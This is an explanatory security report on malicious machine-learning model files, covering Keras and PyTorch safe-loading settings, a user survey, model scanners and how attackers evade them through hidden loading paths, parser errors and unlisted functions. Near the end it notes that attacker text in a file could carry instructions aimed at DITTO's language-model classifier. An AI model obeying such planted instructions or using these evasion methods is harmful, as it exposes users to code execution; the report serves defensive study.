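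CVE-2025-9905 was simple to exploit because Keras silently ignored safe mode when loading .h5 files, even if the user had explicitly turned it on. The documentation did say that safe mode applied only to the newer format. But according to the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the person who reported the flaw informally asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none guessed correctly even after reading the documentation. Google's security team declined to treat the problem as a vulnerability, but Keras's developers fixed it by extending safe mode to .h5 files.

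The 2026 flaw involved a type of layer that loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the .keras file. According to *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability*, a copy of the advisory from the security company Corgea, the attacker's code runs when the model processes an input, so loading the model may look normal. TensorFlow's warning that an untrusted graph amounts to untrusted code therefore also applied to .keras files.

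Three of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were in Skops, a library that asks the user to review and approve a list of unfamiliar types before loading a model. In two of them, Skops checked one part of an entry but used another, so a user could approve something harmless and load something else. In the third, a feature for writing a model's documentation switched to pickle without warning if the file was not a ZIP archive. Skops's developers fixed the first two in version 0.12.0 and the third in 0.13.0.

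Such failures often happen because a program uses something other than what it checked. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes another case, in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models. The library downloaded a model in two requests and checked for custom code only at the first, so code that appeared later could run without the user's permission. Version 0.38.0 fixed this.

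Fixes also help only those who install them. Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads after the release of 3.9.0, which had the first fix, and found that releases from 2023 were still downloaded more often than most newer ones.

### How users understand the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning to find out how much such settings reassure them. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, and did not tell them that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, the analysis covers only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine of the 53 worked mainly in cybersecurity.

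The participants saw four short programs that load a shared model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. In each pair, one program had the security setting on and the other had it off. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each program and explained any discomfort.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about arbitrary code, off | Worried about arbitrary code, on |
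|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Both settings block real attacks, so it is reasonable to feel safer with either one on, but concern about Keras fell too far. Only eight people were still concerned, and four of them were cybersecurity specialists. Of the other 44 participants, only four saw arbitrary code as a risk. Google's security team did not share the participants' confidence.

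The PyTorch answers suggest that a setting's name can also mislead people by not sounding like a warning, as "safe mode off" does. With `weights_only` off, `torch.load` will run any code in a pickle file, yet participants were more comfortable with that program than with the one that turned off Keras's safe mode, and barely half mentioned arbitrary code.

The survey cannot show how much of this is due to the names. In the program with `weights_only` on, participants also read that they would have to get the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code, and some may have rated the program lower for that reason. The sample was small and not representative, as the researchers acknowledge, but both differences are statistically significant (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and p = 0.005 for PyTorch).

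The researchers also asked about hubs that scan their models, and 39 of the 53 said that using one would make them more comfortable.

### When the loader refuses a model

A refusal means the file references something outside the allowlist. It doesn't show that the file is malicious, and it is normal for YOLO and Flair models. The user then has three options besides giving up on the model.

The best option is to get the model in another format, usually safetensors. If the repository has no such version, the publisher may be willing to provide one. A conversion by someone else is less useful because the user then has to trust a second stranger with the weights. PyTorch's security policy describes safetensors as the safest format but also the most limited, so it will not work for a model that needs more than its weights and a known architecture.

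The second option is to extend the allowlist after reviewing the callables that `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists. For each one, the user should find the source code in an official copy of the library and work out what the callable could do, not just how this file appears to use it, because the file can call an allowed function with any arguments. Allowing a class lets the file create objects of that class and set their contents.

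A class that only stores a few settings is usually easy to approve. A general-purpose function such as `getattr` is a poor candidate, even when the model's use of it looks harmless, because it can fetch callables that are not on the approved list. Many YOLO models use `getattr`, which makes this option unattractive for them. If the callables pass review, the user can approve them for a single load with PyTorch's `safe_globals`. Using `add_safe_globals` instead leaves them approved for every later file that the same program loads, until the list is cleared.

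The last option is to load the file in isolation, in a container or virtual machine that has no network connection and nothing worth stealing. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw that let a model run code when loaded, which attackers could have used to steal cloud credentials, API keys, SSH keys for other computers, and private datasets. The isolated environment should therefore contain the model file, the necessary libraries and some harmless test data, but no personal folders or saved passwords. Limits on memory and running time protect against the denial-of-service attacks that `weights_only` does not stop. The user should delete the environment afterwards.

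Malicious code can still run in such an environment, but it has little to steal and no direct way to send anything out. A virtual machine is harder to escape from than a container because it has its own operating system core, while a container shares that of the computer it runs on. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, a program that makes models available over a network, warns that loading an untrusted model in a container does not guarantee isolation. A virtual machine is the better choice for a file the user has good reason to suspect.

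A sandbox does not protect anything that the user puts inside it. PyTorch's security policy advises against giving an untrusted model sensitive data even there. Even without network access, malicious code could hide that data in a file that the user later copies out.

If the user converts the model to safetensors inside the restricted environment, malicious code may have changed the weights before the conversion. The original pickle file should stay in isolation even if it loaded without incident, because an attack can also begin at inference.

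## Why model scanners miss malicious files

Unlike a restricted loader, a scanner leaves the user to decide whether to load a file. Applegate and Kellas describe scanners as the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickle files. They are convenient because a model that passes the scan loads normally, without the user having to approve any callables. But the normal loader will also run any malicious code the scanner missed.

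### What each kind of scanner looks for

| Method | Example | What leads to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | ClamAV | Bytes that match a pattern from known malware |
| Denylist | ModelScan | A callable on a list of dangerous ones |
| Allowlist | Fickling | Any callable missing from a list of harmless ones |
| Both lists | PickleScan | A callable on the denylist, or, with a milder warning, one on neither list |
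| Tracing | ModelTracer | A suspicious action while the model loads in a sandbox |

Cisco has extended ClamAV, its free antivirus program, to detect deserialisation risks in common model files such as .pt and .pkl. Hugging Face still states on its pickle-scanning page that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, but this is out of date.

ModelScan, from Protect AI, reads several formats besides pickle, including Keras's .h5 files and TensorFlow's SavedModel. It also has a list of unsafe operators for SavedModel. Fickling gained a scanner in September 2025. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that the developers chose an allowlist because the existing scanners all searched for known dangerous imports.

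PickleScan treats callables on its denylist as dangerous and those on its allowlist as harmless. It reports all others as suspicious and leaves the judgement to the user.

ModelTracer has to load the file, whereas the other tools only read it. It grew out of Casey and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). Their method records the Python functions that run and the system calls (requests to the operating system) made while the file loads. It then searches the record for a fixed set of actions, such as starting another program, connecting to a network or changing a file's permissions.

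Legitimate libraries do these things too. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that 84% of the models the method flagged were harmless. Any malicious code has also run by the time the result appears, so Qin and colleagues consider ModelTracer unsafe to use on one's own computer.

Ali and Case built a newer tracing tool, ModelShield, which separates the model's system calls from those of the surrounding software. It also runs the model on an artificial input, so it can catch an attack that begins only at inference. On the 336 models that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall, ModelShield flagged none of the harmless ones but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones.

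Most of the missed files did something harmless when they ran, such as printing a message, and a user may not mind those. Of the nine more worrying misses, five needed Python packages that the test computer lacked, and four targeted Windows while the test ran on Linux. ModelShield caught the first five once the test computer had the packages. So a clean trace applies only to the system it was made on.

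### What Hugging Face runs and what its users see

Hugging Face runs ClamAV on every file in a repository each time the publisher changes something, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It uses PickleScan for pickle files and also shows results from scanners made by outside companies. Protect AI's Guardian catches pickle, Keras and other exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds for malicious use, because code inside a model file is often harmless. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs (VirusTotal, 2025).

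The website combines these results into one label for each file. Digregorio and colleagues found in 2025 that this label is the most severe verdict from any scanner, so one scanner's detection can make up for the others' misses. One of their test files, which exploited the first of the Keras flaws, was labeled "Unsafe" although only Protect AI's scanner had caught it. One scanner's false alarm is also enough to get a harmless file labeled unsafe.

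A malicious file can be labeled "Safe" when no scanner can read its format. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files, and both received that label because none of the scanners supported Skops, so none reported a problem.

Coverage of other formats used to be poor too. In 2024 Casey and colleagues examined 13,466 model files in formats that can run code. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of them, mainly because it checked only pickle. The files were not necessarily malicious, so this figure doesn't show how many attacks the scanner missed.

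The recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted give a newer picture of the labels.

| Hugging Face's scan result | Pickle files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

About a third of the files with a result carry the label "caution", which gives users little help in deciding whether a file is safe. The 685 files without a result are easy to overlook. Hugging Face explains that a missing badge for the ClamAV scan can mean that the scan is still running, has not started or failed with an error, so a missing badge is not evidence that a file passed.

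### A test of four scanners

The most thorough study of how malicious pickle files get past scanners is *The Art of Hide and Seek*, which Liu, Meng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They tested PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and two online services that scan files for Hugging Face: its own version of PickleScan and Protect AI's scanner. They varied how the pickle was packed inside the model file, whether the file contained a fault that could stop a scanner, and which function carried out the attack.

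| What varied | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loading path, the steps by which a library unpacks a model file to reach the pickle | 22 | All four scanners missed 19 |
| Error condition, a fault that stops a scanner | 9 | All four scanners missed 7 |
| Function that does the harm | 133 | The best scanner missed 89%, the others nearly all |

These figures show how many options an attacker has after doing some research. They are not miss rates for ordinary malware, because the researchers were looking for gaps, while an attacker who copies an old example will often choose a function that is on every denylist. The scanner versions date from 2025, and their developers have since fixed some of the gaps.

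### Pickles that the scanner never reaches

A scanner has to find a pickle before it can check it. The pickle may be inside an archive, which may itself be inside another archive, and the contents may be compressed. Model-loading libraries support many such formats, partly so that users can still open old files. If a library can unpack a format that the scanner can't, the library will run a pickle that the scanner hasn't checked.

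Liu and colleagues found 22 loading paths in five libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. To test whether scanners could reach the pickle, regardless of which function an attack called, they used the same easily recognised attack every time, so any scanner that reached the pickle should have raised an alarm. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only three of the paths, and not all of those completely.

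A scanner can also miss malicious code when it misidentifies the file type. Up to version 0.0.30, PickleScan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch uses the contents. If a malicious file was an ordinary pickle with a PyTorch extension, PickleScan read it the wrong way and returned an error without finding the malicious code, but PyTorch still loaded the file. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes this flaw (CVE-2025-10155) and two others. JFrog's researchers reported all three in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September.

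Attackers have started to use these gaps. In March 2026 somebody uploaded a model to Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, packed in an old archive layout that PyTorch still accepts. None of the site's scanners had flagged it when Ali and Case found it three days later, after 108 downloads. They believe it is the first documented real-world use of one of the loading paths that Liu and colleagues described. The file's size was a reason for suspicion, because the repository claimed to hold a language model that would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, and the file was only 10.2 kilobytes.

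To avoid missing malicious files, scanners should unpack each file exactly as the library that loads it does. Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, on this principle. Scanners need continual updates, though, because any library can add a format or change how it opens one. When a scanner doesn't recognise how a file is packed, it should report that it couldn't scan the file, and the user should treat the file as unscanned.

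Library developers can also remove a loading path, but they don't always want to. Keras closed one in version 3.9.0. TorchServe's developers said the path reported to them was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one path in NeMo but postponed a decision on another for a year because closing it would have made the program unusable.

### Errors that stop the scanner but not the loader

A scanner may find the pickle but fail to read all of it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious PyTorch models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. Each contained a pickle with a reverse shell near the beginning and an error soon after it.

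Python's loader carries out each opcode as it reads it, so the reverse shell had already started when the loader reached the fault and stopped. PickleScan instead checked that the pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so the fault ended the scan before that search began.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a pickle file that only wrote a short text file. PickleScan gave a security warning for the intact version. It reported an error but no dangerous function for a version with a fault near the end. Loading the faulty version also ended in an error, but only after the text file had been written to disk.

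The two models were also compressed in an unusual format that `torch.load` cannot open by default, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why PickleScan passed them. A victim would have had to unpack the models before loading them, and they looked more like a trial of the technique than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report on 20 January and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickle files.

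A scanner can also miss a malicious pickle because of a fault in the ZIP archive around it. The archive stores a checksum for each file so that programs can detect damage. PickleScan used Python's ZIP library, which stops with an error if a checksum is wrong. The scanner then halts without analysing the contents, according to *CVE-2025-10156* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). PyTorch skips the check and loads the file anyway. This flaw in PickleScan was the second of the three that JFrog reported.

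Six of the nine error conditions that Liu and colleagues found also arise in Python's ZIP library, and the other three arise in the scanners' own code. Using several scanners helps little against those six if all the scanners rely on that library.

Applegate and Kellas report that all the public pickle scanners they know of read opcodes with the same disassembler, Python's pickletools module. If pickletools raises an error on a file that the loader accepts, an attacker may be able to get past all of these scanners at once. They built PickleFuzzer for this reason and used it to find 14 discrepancies between the disassembler and the two loaders.

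PickleFuzzer replaces anything its random opcodes try to import with harmless stand-ins. It then checks whether one implementation raised an error that another didn't, and whether the two loaders ended with the same objects in memory. In a week it recorded more than 42 million files that produced different errors across implementations, but nearly all were repetitions. It found 13 of the 14 distinct discrepancies in the first six minutes, and the last in a second run with larger inputs.

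One of the four discrepancies that could get a file past a scanner was in how the implementations read numbers. Applegate and Kellas used it to make a test file that ran commands when loaded, although PickleScan's summary showed no malicious content. Python's maintainers have fixed three of the four, and the last was still open when the paper appeared in May 2026. A scanner gets these fixes only if it runs on a corrected version of Python.

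There are probably more discrepancies than the 14 PickleFuzzer found. A researcher who hadn't seen its results spent about 60 hours searching by hand and also found 14, but only ten were the same. PickleFuzzer had missed the other four, including one that the paper marks as relevant to security.

Scans often fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested ModelScan 0.8.6 on 135 artificial cases, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. The scanner reached a verdict on only 67 cases. All 67 verdicts were correct, but 48 of the unfinished cases were malicious. Counting only completed scans would give ModelScan a perfect score.

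Two other scanners, Fickling and ModelAudit, caught all 48, but both also flagged nearly every harmless case they examined. Their result is therefore weaker evidence for running a second scanner than it seems.

Scanners can reduce this problem by reading opcodes in the same order as the loader and reporting whatever they found before an error. JFrog advises users to remove a model if its scan fails for any reason. An automatic check that tests only whether the scanner found malware will count a failed scan as a pass.

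A restricted loader such as `weights_only` largely avoids both this problem and hidden pickles, because the same program checks and loads the file, leaving no separate scanner to interpret it differently.

### Harmful calls through functions on no list

A scanner that finds the pickle and reads it correctly must still determine whether the callables in it are dangerous. A denylist of the few basic Python functions that run commands or code is not enough, because many other functions use them. For example, a library function that runs the library's own tests or identifies the computer's processor may pass its arguments to one of these basic functions. A pickle file can call the library function directly, and a scanner that checks only for the basic functions won't flag it.

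A complete denylist would have to include every such function in every library that a victim might have installed. Trail of Bits considers this impossible in practice. Libraries add functions with each release, and companies have private libraries that no scanner developer has seen. An attacker needs to find only one function missing from the list. Listing every function that could conceivably do harm would not work either, because legitimate models, such as the YOLO models, use some of them.

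The list of functions an attacker can use grows quickly. Liu and colleagues found 133 after searching only Python's standard library and three common packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. A program narrowed the functions down to 447 candidates, a language model tried to write a working attack with each, and the researchers did some additional work by hand. About half of the 133 could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files.

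Their search was also incomplete. They checked 150 of the functions that the program had discarded, and eight looked usable. A denylist for all of Python will certainly miss some functions too, since even a deliberate search of four code collections did.

A callable's name may also be missing from the import opcodes, as with the altered registry Qin and colleagues discovered. A denylist can fail even on a function its author anticipated. In CVE-2025-10157, the third flaw JFrog reported, PickleScan compared complete module names with its denylist, so it rated a callable from a submodule of a listed module as suspicious rather than dangerous.

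A scanner that uses an allowlist flags every function not on the list. If the list's author forgets a harmless function, the result is a false alarm, but the scanner also catches harmful functions that nobody has reported yet. PickleScan's own security advisories support this approach. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, which covers a flaw fixed in version 1.0.4, suggests switching to an allowlist or treating unknown callables as dangerous by default.

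JFrog argues against strict allowlists, saying they slow developers down and encourage them to bypass security. It considers a denylist kept up to date by a research team a better balance. JFrog sells such a service, but its concern is reasonable. Flair's developers, for example, switched off PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models would load.

Scanners also flag harmless files. In tests by Lan and colleagues, Fickling flagged all 50 of the harmless cases for which it returned a verdict. Those cases contained custom instructions for rebuilding objects, which a cautious tool might reasonably flag, so the result is little evidence of how it treats ordinary models. Still, if a scanner flags every unusual file, the user has as much work to do as without one.

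PickleScan combines lists to soften this choice, but it leaves the user to judge the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues compare the result to crying wolf, because people who see many warnings about harmless callables stop reading them. Those who do read the warnings may not recognize a dangerous callable, because many of the 133 functions have innocent-sounding names.

For a single download, the allowlist is better. A hub that scans millions of files can't investigate every unfamiliar callable, but somebody vetting one model can usually look up a few names or choose another model. A missed attack also does that person far more harm than a false alarm.

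### What developers have fixed since

PickleScan has changed the most. By November 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of security advisories for open-source software, listed 39 for it. The table shows some of the flaws its maintainer has fixed. The version numbers for the earlier fixes come from Safety CLI, a vulnerability database.

| Flaw in PickleScan | What went wrong | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
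| CVE-2025-1716 | The denylist was incomplete | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1889 | The scanner overlooked pickle files hidden inside a PyTorch archive | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1944 | A manipulated ZIP archive stopped the scan | 0.0.23 |
| PYSEC-2026-1788 | The scanner misread an import opcode and stopped | 0.0.27 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | The scanner trusted the file extension | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | A wrong checksum stopped the scan | 0.0.31 |
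| CVE-2025-10157 | The denylist did not cover submodules | 0.0.31 |
| PYSEC-2026-456 | The scanner did not treat a harmful callable as dangerous | 1.0.4 |

PickleScan has so many advisories partly because many people have examined it, and a scanner with none may have had less attention. A lack of known flaws can also be temporary. Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* listed none for version 1.0.0, released in January 2026, but the flaw fixed in 1.0.4 also affected 1.0.0.

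A flaw fixed in one scanner can remain in another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) describes a mistake shared by PickleScan and ModelScan that matches one of Liu and colleagues' nine error conditions. PickleScan's maintainer corrected it in August 2025. When Ali and Case tested newer versions of both scanners on the same case in 2026, ModelScan 0.8.8 still missed it.

That case was part of a larger retest by Ali and Case. They ran the scanners on 15 of Liu and colleagues' function cases, ten cases in which the packing or a fault hides the attack, and 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face.

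| Scanner and version | Function cases caught (of 15) | Packing and fault cases caught (of 10) | Real malicious models caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 15 | 3 | 33 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 14 | 5 | 38 |

The function results look much better than in the original study, but the 15 cases include several well-known functions that every denylist contains, so they don't show that the scanners now catch most of the 133. Fickling's allowlist caught all 15, as expected, but Fickling found only three of the ten hidden attacks because it can't open most of the archives to check the pickles inside.

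The 41 real models evaded scanners in all three ways. The denylists in ModelScan and PickleScan omitted some functions, including ones that connect to a network, and neither scanner could open several kinds of compressed file. ModelAudit missed three models because it hung before producing a result. ModelShield had selected the models, so the comparison leaves out any attack that ModelShield missed. In a separate check of 10,000 uploads, ModelShield had caught only five of the eight malicious models that the other scanners found.

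## Deciding what a scanner's verdict is worth

How much a scan report should change a user's opinion of a file depends on how often the scanner flags harmless files and how often it passes malicious ones. Several teams measured both rates in 2026. Their results differ widely, even for the same scanner, mostly because they counted different things.

### A benchmark of 1,051 files

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published a test of four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. Of the malicious files, 83 came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled to test PickleBall. Qin's team made the other nine, of which seven hide the pickle in unusual packing and two exploit the extension registry.

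| Scanner | Files read (of 1,051) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Malicious files with no warning (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 7 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0 |

Both error rates exclude files that a scanner could not read, so PickleScan's 0% miss rate leaves out seven malicious files that it failed to open. The last column, derived from the study's breakdown of the files, counts malicious files that a scanner could not read as misses, which doubles ModelScan's miss rate to 17%.

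The harmless files are not typical downloads. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had labelled another 21 "unsafe". ModelScan failed to read about 209 of the 685, so it would probably do better on typical downloads.

Qin and colleagues call their collection PickleBench, but Pradhan and colleagues use the same name for a program that inserts attacks into harmless models. A score "on PickleBench" therefore means little without the authors' names.

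### How DITTO judges a file

The other three scanners judge a callable mainly by its name. DITTO tries to work out what the file does with it.

DITTO first runs the library function that the user would use to load the model, such as `torch.load`. The library unpacks the file as usual, and DITTO intercepts the pickle just before Python would execute it. This avoids the hidden-pickle problem, provided the user has chosen the right loading function.

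DITTO then emulates the pickle machine. It executes routine opcodes, such as those that push a number or a string onto the stack. When an opcode would import, call or modify an object, DITTO instead puts a placeholder on the stack that records the operation and the objects involved. In the 37-byte example, the first placeholder would stand for the function `len` and the second for the result of calling it on "alarm".

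The resulting record is long, so DITTO removes the steps that involve only callables on PyTorch's `weights_only` allowlist. It keeps the remaining sensitive steps and everything they depend on. This cut the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then describes how the file uses each remaining callable and classifies the file as probably harmless or malicious. Under its instructions, a harmless model should call only what it needs to load its structure and weights.

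DITTO could therefore clear a YOLO model that the other scanners had flagged for using `getattr`. The record showed that the file fetched a method of its own detection layer and never touched the disk or the network. Trimming the record also made the verdicts more accurate. When the researchers gave the language model the full record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

The two extension-registry files show why the order of steps matters. Each file changes which callable a number stands for, then refers to the callable by that number. ModelScan read both files and passed them, while a bug made Fickling fail on both. PickleScan warned about an unfamiliar import rather than the harmful function. DITTO tracks changes to the registry and treats anything fetched through it as unresolved, so the language model receives both the change and the later call.

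The language model is also the least predictable part of DITTO. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The 24 were demonstrations, such as files that run a command only to print a message. They arguably fall outside a narrower definition of "malicious", but most users would want to know that a model file runs commands. Even the default model produced 20 false alarms in three runs, including seven in which its own reasoning described the file as harmless.

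The record can also contain text written by the attacker, including instructions to the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and the language model still recognised the attack, but one trial is weak evidence. Anyone with doubts can read the trimmed record, which does not depend on the language model. By default, DITTO sends the record to an outside company's server, which may rule the tool out for a confidential model.

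DITTO's miss rate of 0% also warrants some caution. A scanner with a true miss rate of 3% would still catch all 92 files about 6% of the time, and the team that built DITTO chose the test files.

### A classifier that ignores names

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its scanner measures only each opcode's share of all the opcodes in the file, ignoring names and arguments. In the `len` example, the opcode for short strings makes up a third of the total, and each of the other six makes up a ninth. A classifier learns from labelled files which mixtures are typical of attacks.

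Replacing `len` with a function that deletes files would leave all the shares unchanged, so the classifier can recognise the usual structure of a malicious file but can't detect whether the file does harm.

Researchers collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face and labelled 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious after reconstructing the equivalent Python code. Their best classifier, a random forest, caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test and flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones.

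SafePickle has an F1 score of about 82% on malicious files, against 63% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The paper reports 90% for SafePickle, but that figure averages its score for malicious files with a higher one for harmless files, while the scanners' scores cover only malicious files. SafePickle's lead is clear, though the percentages correspond to a test set with only 16 malicious files, of which it missed two.

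SafePickle did worse on files from outside its own collection. After training on that collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files in PickleBall's dataset but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81% for this test, below PickleScan's 87%. The 81% is hard to reproduce, because those rates give an F1 score of about 59% with the 255 harmless and 82 malicious files they list.

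Their results for other scanners also look doubtful. They report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in both collections, whereas Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged only 6.3% of nearly the same PickleBall files.

SafePickle caught all nine test files with unusual packing and all five models in a small set of real malicious ones. The researchers leave to future work how it copes with an attacker who deliberately changes the mix of opcodes. They released their data but not their code, so for now users can't run SafePickle on a download.

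### Two opposite results for Fickling

In Qin and colleagues' test, Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files. But its developers at Trail of Bits report that it cleared 99% of harmless files and caught every malicious one.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different parts of the tool. The documentation, PyPI's *Fickling*, describes two protections. One runs while a program is loading a model and blocks any import outside an allowlist made for machine-learning libraries. The other is a general safety check for any pickle file, which also looks for oddities such as a result that the file computes but never uses.

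The 99% refers to the machine-learning allowlist. Trail of Bits built the list by reviewing the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. It then tested Fickling on clean files from public repositories and on copies it had injected with attacks. The clean test files were therefore probably similar to the files used to build the list, which makes a good result more likely.

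Qin and colleagues don't give Fickling's version or the command they ran. But they say its default allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, which is consistent with the general check. With a list that short, Fickling would flag even the thermometer model's weights, because PyTorch rebuilds each tensor with its own function, which isn't on the list.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), the general check was also supposed to check imports against the machine-learning allowlist, but a bug in versions up to 0.1.11 made it skip that step for every import. A harmful function missing from the denylist could therefore pass as "likely safe". The bug would cause missed detections, not false alarms, so it doesn't explain the 99.5%. It does affect the retest by Ali and Case, who used version 0.1.11. If they ran the general check, other rules must have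 caught the malicious files.

Fickling's verdicts range from "likely safe" through "suspicious" to "overtly malicious", so the false-alarm rate also depends on which verdicts the tester counts as alarms. DefectDojo, a program that gathers results from security tools, leaves out "likely safe" verdicts because they show only that Fickling found nothing.

PickleScan's false-alarm rate also differs between studies. Ohayon and colleagues found a rate of about 7% on PickleBall's collection, counting only files that PickleScan listed as infected. Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 38% on nearly the same files, apparently because they also counted milder warnings about unfamiliar callables.

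A published rate applies only to a particular scanner version, command and definition of a warning. Readers can quickly check their own setup by scanning a few models from well-known publishers. If the scanner flags them all, its warning about a stranger's file is very weak evidence that the file is malicious.

### What a warning is worth

A scanner's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Somebody looking at a warning needs to know the share of flagged files that are malicious, which also depends on how common malicious files are.

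Pradhan and colleagues cite two studies that counted malicious models on Hugging Face. One found 91 among about 760,000, or roughly 1 in 8,400, and the other found 14 among 12,793, or roughly 1 in 900. Both counts include only what the researchers' tools detected, so the true proportions may be higher.

Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious. A scanner with PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 28.7% will flag about 2,870 of the 9,999 harmless files, along with the malicious one. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it will flag about 70 harmless files. So even with DITTO, a flagged file is far more likely to be harmless than malicious. If 1 file in 900 is malicious, DITTO's rate gives about six false alarms for each true one, but PickleScan's still gives about 260.

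JFrog says its own scanner reduced false positives by 96%. If the false positive rate was originally similar to PickleScan's 28.7%, it would now be about 1.1%. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, that would mean about 115 false alarms for each malicious file.

The same calculation is easier to adapt to a particular file in terms of odds. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $m$ is the miss rate, a scan changes the odds that a file is malicious as follows:

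$$\text{after a warning: odds} \times \frac{1-m}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{after a clean report: odds} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

The first fraction compares how often malicious and harmless files get a warning, and the second compares how often they get a clean report. A result of 1 means the verdict doesn't help the user judge whether the file is malicious.

| Scanner | A warning multiplies the odds by | A clean report multiplies the odds by |
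|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 19 | 0.09 |
| PickleScan | 3.5 | 0 |
| Fickling, as Qin and colleagues ran it | 0.99 | About 2 |
| DITTO | 143 | 0 |

Fickling's verdicts provide no information because it flags nearly everything. Only about six of the files it read got a clean report, and one of those was malicious, which is why its row seems to show that a clean report makes a file more suspicious.

The user's starting odds should reflect what they already know about the file. A repository created yesterday, with a name one letter away from a popular model's, might justify odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% probability that the file is malicious. A DITTO warning would then raise the probability to about 88%. For a randomly chosen file with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the same warning would raise it to only 1.4%.

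### What a clean report is worth

Going by ModelScan's figures, a clean report looks quite reassuring. It multiplies the odds that a model is malicious by 0.084 / 0.951, or about 0.09, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 1 in 113,000.

That assumes the file resembles the malicious files in the benchmark, most of which came from public collections that scanner developers could study. Attackers can also download ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling and try them on a file before publishing it. The best scanner in Liu and colleagues' tests missed 89% of the harmful functions they had found. With that miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, both used only for illustration, a clean report multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by 0.89 / 0.95, or about 0.94. The probability barely falls, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,700.

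An attacker who keeps revising a file until the scanner passes it raises the miss rate to 100%. The clean report is then worthless.

Some attackers are careful and others are careless. If each group produced half of all malicious files, and a scanner missed 89% of the careful group's files and 8.4% of the careless group's, a clean report would roughly halve the odds that a file is malicious. About nine in ten of the malicious files that got through would come from careful attackers. Scanning is still worthwhile because it removes the crude attacks with little effort, but the malicious files it misses are more dangerous than the average malicious file.

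A second scanner often lowers the odds by less than another factor of 0.09, because many scanners share the same disassembler and ZIP library and so can make the same mistakes. Multiplying by 0.09 twice, for a combined factor of about 0.008, is correct only if the two scanners make their mistakes independently.

The zeros for PickleScan and DITTO are also uncertain. Either result is compatible with a true miss rate of 3%, which would give about 0.04 for PickleScan and 0.03 for DITTO, again only for files like those in the benchmark. A scan that ends in an error leaves the odds unchanged, or raises them if the file seems designed to cause the error.

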